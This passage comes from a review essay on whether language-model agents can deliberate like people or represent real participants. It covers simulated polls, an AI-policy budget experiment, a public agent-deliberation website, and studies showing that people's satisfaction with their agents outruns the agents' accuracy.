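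The personas also exaggerated the differences between groups, which made the agents' task harder than the one people faced. A closer comparison would start the agents with the same level of diversity as the human participants and use more topics. Flechtner describes the test as diagnostic rather than confirmatory, and it cannot support the broader claim that engineered diversity fails to produce human-like deliberation. It does show that making agents disagree at the start does not guarantee a better discussion.

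### Comparing models with individual participants

Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the index's survey to 54 models, which did not discuss it with each other. They compared the models' answers with those of 526 participants in 24 human deliberations. People averaged 0.34 on the index and models averaged 0.18, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases.

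Results varied widely around the average. People consistently outperformed 23 of the models but were about level with the other 31. Larger, newer and reasoning models did not reliably do better. The comparison also favours people, because they answered after deliberating, while the models had no access to the discussions. It measures how well an ordinary model's answers fit the way a particular group came to reason.

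### A real poll, repeated with newer models

Jang and colleagues addressed several of these objections with newer models, three rounds of discussion and a temperature of 1. They repeated a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Using survey records, they gave each of 498 agents a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated the process with six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

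Of the real panel members who chose a side, 57% initially wanted construction to resume. That share was 59.3% after they studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. With all six models, a majority of agents opposed resuming construction after the debates. With Qwen 3.8 Flash, support fell from 89% to 43%.

Much of this movement did not depend on discussion. When the agents wrote monologues instead, final support was within 9 percentage points of the debate result for every model. Agents were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when the same argument had no stated source. When the researchers presented the argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents switched.

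Jang and colleagues considered whether the models' knowledge of the real outcome had distorted the results. All six models knew that the panel had recommended resuming construction, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than 2 points closer to the panel.

The simulation was still much simpler than the real event, which included expert presentations, questions and moderators. Five facts about a person are also too few to predict most of their opinions, and the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off. But randomness, newer models and real respondents' profiles did not produce human-like changes of opinion, which makes it harder to attribute Flechtner's findings to temperature or a missing third round.

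Agent groups can also agree too readily when they start with real people's answers. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, and gave each agent one participant's starting answer. In the main sensitivity analysis, agent groups reached full consensus more often than human groups by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap was nearly the same when Shao compared groups matched for participation. The agents' consensus was not a reliable sign that their answer was right.

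Some results resemble human deliberation. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion among small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved their collective judgment more than combining their separate answers did. Individual models' judgments improved too, as people's do in small groups. The benefit required models from different families, which may be why debate added little in earlier experiments with five copies of one model. This is good evidence that agents can learn from one another, but it concerns the quality of their judgments, not the range of views they represent.

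### Must a system reason as people do?

A system can represent people's views without reasoning as they do. An opinion poll can accurately measure how many residents want a car-free centre, though it involves no reasoning. Similarly, a program can compile a list of arguments that covers every viewpoint without weighing them against each other.

The Deliberative Reason Index is therefore a poor substitute for a coverage score. Five identical supporters of the closure would score a perfect 1 while representing one viewpoint, and five agents representing five viewpoints could score badly if their preferences did not follow from their stated considerations. The index also depends on its list of statements, just as a coverage score depends on its list of viewpoints. If no statement mentions the distance from the bus stop to the clinic, the index cannot show whether the agents considered it.

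Human-like reasoning matters more when an agent's revised position is meant to represent a person's. A designer might report that simulated shop owners accepted the closure after hearing an offer of morning deliveries. That report is useful only if real shop owners would respond similarly, and the Shin-Kori results give little reason to assume they would.

In the persona test, agents' considerations became more alike while their preferences stayed apart. A mediator that used only their final comments to explain why people disagree could list every position correctly but give reasons that the people holding those positions would not.

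Flechtner similarly distinguishes between using a model as a tool and treating it as a participant whose conclusions count in their own right. A tool might summarise evidence for an assembly or suggest considerations that a member has overlooked, leaving people to judge them. Flechtner accepts such uses, but argues that treating current models as participants is unjustified and that the Habermas Machine implicitly does so.

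Jang and colleagues also see more promise in agents as a source of arguments than as a model of the public. Their agents gave nearly twice as many distinct reasons by the end of a debate as at the start, and most gave reasons for both sides. The benchmark surveys recorded people's opinions but not their reasons, so the researchers could not check whether real people hold the extra ones. An agent speaking for the wheelchair user can usefully add the clinic to the list of concerns, but only she can say whether cleaner air would be worth a six-week wait for a permit.

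## How do people judge agents that deliberate for them?

If a system let the wheelchair user instruct the agent that speaks for her, she could tell it how long she would wait for a permit. Several recent systems let real people instruct their agents. People who try these agents mostly like them but would rather take part themselves. Their approval is weak evidence that the agents are accurate, because people often cannot tell how well an agent represents them.

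### Invented personas and instructed agents

When an agent speaks for a wheelchair user whom a designer invented, its statements are at best a guess about what people in her position might say. Nobody authorised them, and no particular person can say they are wrong. When a real driver instructs an agent, its statements are meant to represent what she herself thinks. This is a stronger claim, and she can check it.

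*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also contrasts such agents with a single AI politician meant to listen to everyone. Several countries have had AI candidates of that kind, which drew more attention from the media than from voters. In an augmented democracy, each citizen would control their own agent, which could vote on their behalf.

Correcting an agent does not by itself give it authority. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, accept that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them. One way to respect this difference is to limit what the agent may do. In the largest study of instructed agents so far, the researchers told each agent to attribute views to the person it represented, never to invent a view, and never to accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf.

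### The pluralistic agents study

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 746 US adults, with hypotheses registered in advance. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Each participant helped divide a budget among four priorities on an AI policy topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and payment for the use of personal data.

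Everyone tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- In direct discussion, the participant joined a group chat with four agents that played invented people.
- In the pluralistic agents process, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a similar chat.
- In the single-model process, one model interviewed the participant, read mock interviews with four invented people, and wrote the budget alone.

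In the first two processes, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafted a budget after each round of messages and revised it after the next.

On a final 10-point satisfaction scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. The headline results are that agents recovered 68% of the gap between the single model and direct discussion in satisfaction, and 82% in fairness. The calculation is

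share recovered = (agents − single model) / (direct discussion − single model).

Suppose residents discussing the car-free centre rate the single model 4.0 out of 7, the agents 4.7 and direct discussion 5.0. The agents have closed 0.7 points of the 1.0-point gap between the single model and direct discussion, or 70%. If the ratings were 4.00, 4.07 and 4.10, the share would still be 70%, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. The percentage should therefore be reported with the size of the gap. It also doesn't mean that 70% of residents were satisfied.

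Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction in three ways, and the 68% comes from the measure most favourable to the agents. The table shows the agents' lead over the single model on each measure, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agents' lead | Direct discussion's lead | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
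| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

In the fairness questionnaire, participants judged whether the process was consistent, unbiased, accurate and ethical, and whether they had influenced the outcome. Their fairness ratings did not differ significantly between agents and direct discussion.

"Direct" participation in this study meant talking to AI agents, so the study does not show how much of the value of a human discussion an agent can provide. When asked to compare the agents with a hypothetical discussion among people, participants were evenly split.

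The wording of the final question may also have favored the agents. It described the agent as one "who advocated for your views" and the single model as one that reasoned "without any additional input". Participants could take the second phrase to mean that the model had ignored them, though it had interviewed them too.

People preferred to speak for themselves even though most thought their agent had represented them accurately. Adjusting for their accuracy ratings removed almost none of the satisfaction gap, so perceived inaccuracy does not explain the preference. Some comments suggest that people missed having control. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. Direct discussion also changed people's own budgets slightly more than discussion by agents did, by an average of 15.4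 percentage points compared with 13.9.

### Some instructions buy influence

If every resident has one agent, representation looks equal. Anthis and colleagues tested whether influence was equal too, in 5,947 budget discussions between agents representing simulated people. They randomly varied each agent's instructions, its place in the speaking order and its base model. They then measured how close the group's final budget came to the one its simulated person wanted:

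similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |p(k) − g(k)|,

where p(k) is the percentage that the person wanted for priority k, and g(k) is what the group gave it. If the person wanted 50, 30, 10 and 10, and the group chose 30, 40, 15 and 15, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Agents gained influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later in each round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Arguing from logic rather than emotion made no significant difference to an agent's influence.

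A second set of 6,000 discussions, in which every representative ran on a Gemini model, shows the size of these effects. On average, a group's budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when an agent represented that person in the group than when none did. The table compares other gains with this benefit.

| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group | 6.2 |
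| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | 3.1 |
| Stating the exact percentages wanted | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

The gain from using the longest messages rather than the shortest is more than half the average benefit of having an agent. Asking for more than the person wanted worked no better than stating the true figures, and in the first set of discussions it worked worse.

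Giving each person one agent is therefore not enough for equal representation. A resident who knows how to write instructions could have more influence than a neighbour with equally strong views. The experiment varied each agent separately, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone asked for a long-winded, stubborn agent. The advantages might cancel out, leaving a longer and less pleasant discussion.

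A designer can easily limit some of these advantages by giving every agent the same word limit and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a fixed allowance of messages that agents can use when they choose, but have not tested it. Short word limits leave little room for detail, however. In the human experiment, agents were instructed to write mostly 5 to 15 words per message, which is enough for "she wants permits" but hardly enough to mention the clinic, the bus stop and the six-week wait.

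Cooperativeness is harder to regulate. Agents in other experiments agreed too readily and dropped objections, so a less cooperative agent may protect a minority view. Participants with less cooperative agents also had a more favorable view of being represented, relative to direct discussion. A company that adjusted each agent to please its user could therefore make the agents less cooperative with one another. Giving all agents the same setting would at least prevent any one user from gaining an advantage this way.

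### A public trial

The budget experiment lasted one session, and its participants could not correct their agents afterwards. *Habermolt* describes a public website where users can do so. By May 2026, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The builders evaluated it on representation (how a person's views enter), aggregation (how the system combines them) and revision (how the result changes when people correct their agents or change their minds).

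An agent first interviews its user and saves what it learns in a written memory. It can then join deliberations on a schedule without consulting the user, if it judges that the memory covers the topic. The user can also choose a deliberation and answer questions about it before the agent joins.

Agents working from memory wrote similar opinions. The average cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747).

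Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to be interviewed may differ from other users. But the result suggests that an agent can have a real person's memory and still write what its base model would write without it. Interview questions can also shape the answers. Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for under-15s. Asking about children's mental health pushes the parent towards a ban, while asking about state control of teenagers pushes them away from it.

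The builders compared the site's method of combining opinions, a Schulze vote on statements that the agents write, with nine other methods on ten deliberations. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, decided whether each method's statement represented each agent's user better than a statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. The site's method won 62% of the OpenAI judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the Anthropic judge's, the highest scores in the test. But its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them.

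The builders conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific, but the evidence for this depends on which judge is used. When they told a single model to be specific, its statements scored higher for usefulness, at 3.9 and 2.9. The OpenAI judge rated them much less representative than the baseline (a 26% win rate), whereas the Anthropic judge preferred them 87% of the time. No users rated the statements, so nobody knows which judge was closer to how the people concerned would have rated them.

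Revision failed because people rarely used it. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever changed an opinion submitted in their name, even though the site sent weekly emails showing each user the action that a model judged most likely to misrepresent them. The other 83 may have been content, or may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people will not check an agent's work when the outcome changes nothing.

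Correcting an agent also doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted. If the wheelchair user tells her agent that she opposes any closure without permits, the new memory guides its later opinions, but she has to find and edit each earlier one that it submitted to other deliberations. She therefore has more to check as the agent does more for her.

Low and Duys warn that someone could also abuse the ranking system by entering several agents, or by giving one agent extreme views to pull the result their way. An honest user's single agent would then have less influence, even if it represented that user accurately.

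### Feeling represented and being represented

An agent can satisfy its user and still misstate her views, so testing its accuracy requires a standard other than her satisfaction. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that an agent represents a person if the group reaches the same outcome that it would have reached with the person there. This test is demanding in a group of five but weak in a large vote. If residents back the closure by 60 votes to 40, an agent that votes the wrong way still passes because its vote doesn't change the outcome.

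In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents that expressed their preferences about household energy. Participants corrected a description of themselves, tried the agent on sample questions and refined it where it went wrong. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

Fell then asked the people and their agents new questions separately. Some agents matched their users on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. As a group, the agents gave more uniform answers than the people and never chose a neutral option. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, it was the agent that supported the idea. The people worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about the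 benefits to the grid.

Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages, and their views on unfamiliar topics may have shifted between sessions. Still, the study shows how approval can grow without accuracy, a process Fell calls an "overtrust engine". Participants mostly saw their agents after fixing the errors, and nobody saw the other agents, so they could not know how alike the agents' answers were. Some also adopted their agent's view because they thought it was better than their own.

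People also find it hard to pick the more accurate of two agents. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could delegate to either of two agents. When one agent was more accurate for a participant, 56% chose it, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most participants picked the agent they expected to match them at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

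| Study | What people felt or believed | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, human experiment | Satisfaction, fairness and whether the agent seemed accurate | None independent of the participants |
| *Habermolt* | Not measured | Indirect: similarity of opinions and verdicts by AI judges |
| Fell | Whether the agent represented them well | Agent's and person's answers to new questions |
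| *Should I State or Should I Show?* | Which agent they expected to match them better | How often each agent did match them |

People may recognise a policy as their own even when their agents contributed little to it. Before the budget experiments, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups where they had no agent. Many wanted similar things, and 916 of the policies required human approval for some actions. The 90% figure alone would therefore overstate the agents' contribution. Studies that ask people whether a text represents them, as the OvertonScore survey did, could use the same comparison to test what an agent adds.

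### Would people let an agent speak for them?

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked an online panel of 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI acting on their behalf. Only 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, while 26.6% would let it represent their arguments. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted a human to do so.

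These figures are much lower than the approval in the pluralistic agents study, but the two are hard to compare. CIP asked about comfort with an idea, whereas Anthis and colleagues asked people to rate something they had just used, in an exercise with no real consequences. CIP's survey also isn't representative of the world's population. Two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and all had internet access. The survey measured willingness to delegate, not whether an agent would be accurate.

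The most popular option, chosen by 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide. An agent in that role only has to show people arguments they might otherwise miss, so it doesn't need a mandate from anyone, and invented personas might be enough.

### Do readers attend to the other side?

Offering opposing views does not guarantee that people will read them. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 40 university students as they read about topics such as abortion and universal basic income. On some topics, the students read debates between GPT-4 personas that they could choose or edit. On others, they used a search engine that showed arguments for and against side by side.

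The debates did not significantly increase attention to opposing views. Participants spent 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments in the debates and 54% in the search engine, adjusted for the amount of text and the number of personas on each side. Changes in belief were small and did not differ significantly between the two.

The students' choice of personas may explain part of this. On average, they picked about one more persona that agreed with them than disagreed. The adjustment partly hides the effect, because a student who gives equal time to each of three personas that agree and two that disagree scores 50%, although only 40% of the reading was about the other side. Shi and colleagues also left out sessions in which a student had looked at only one side, so the figures probably overstate how much opposing argument the debate users read.

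The researchers report one advantage, a "buffering effect" that helped the students most inclined to seek agreement. The evidence is thin, with p-values of 0.085 for reading time and 0.15 for the number of times their eyes stopped on the text. Students who chose more opposing personas changed their minds more, but they may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

Newer, stronger models than GPT-4 might hold readers' attention for longer with better-written debates, but they would not stop a supporter of the car-free centre from removing the shop owner and the wheelchair user from the panel. A designer could keep at least one opponent in every debate, or put the main objections in the opening answer, so that readers see them before choosing whom to hear.
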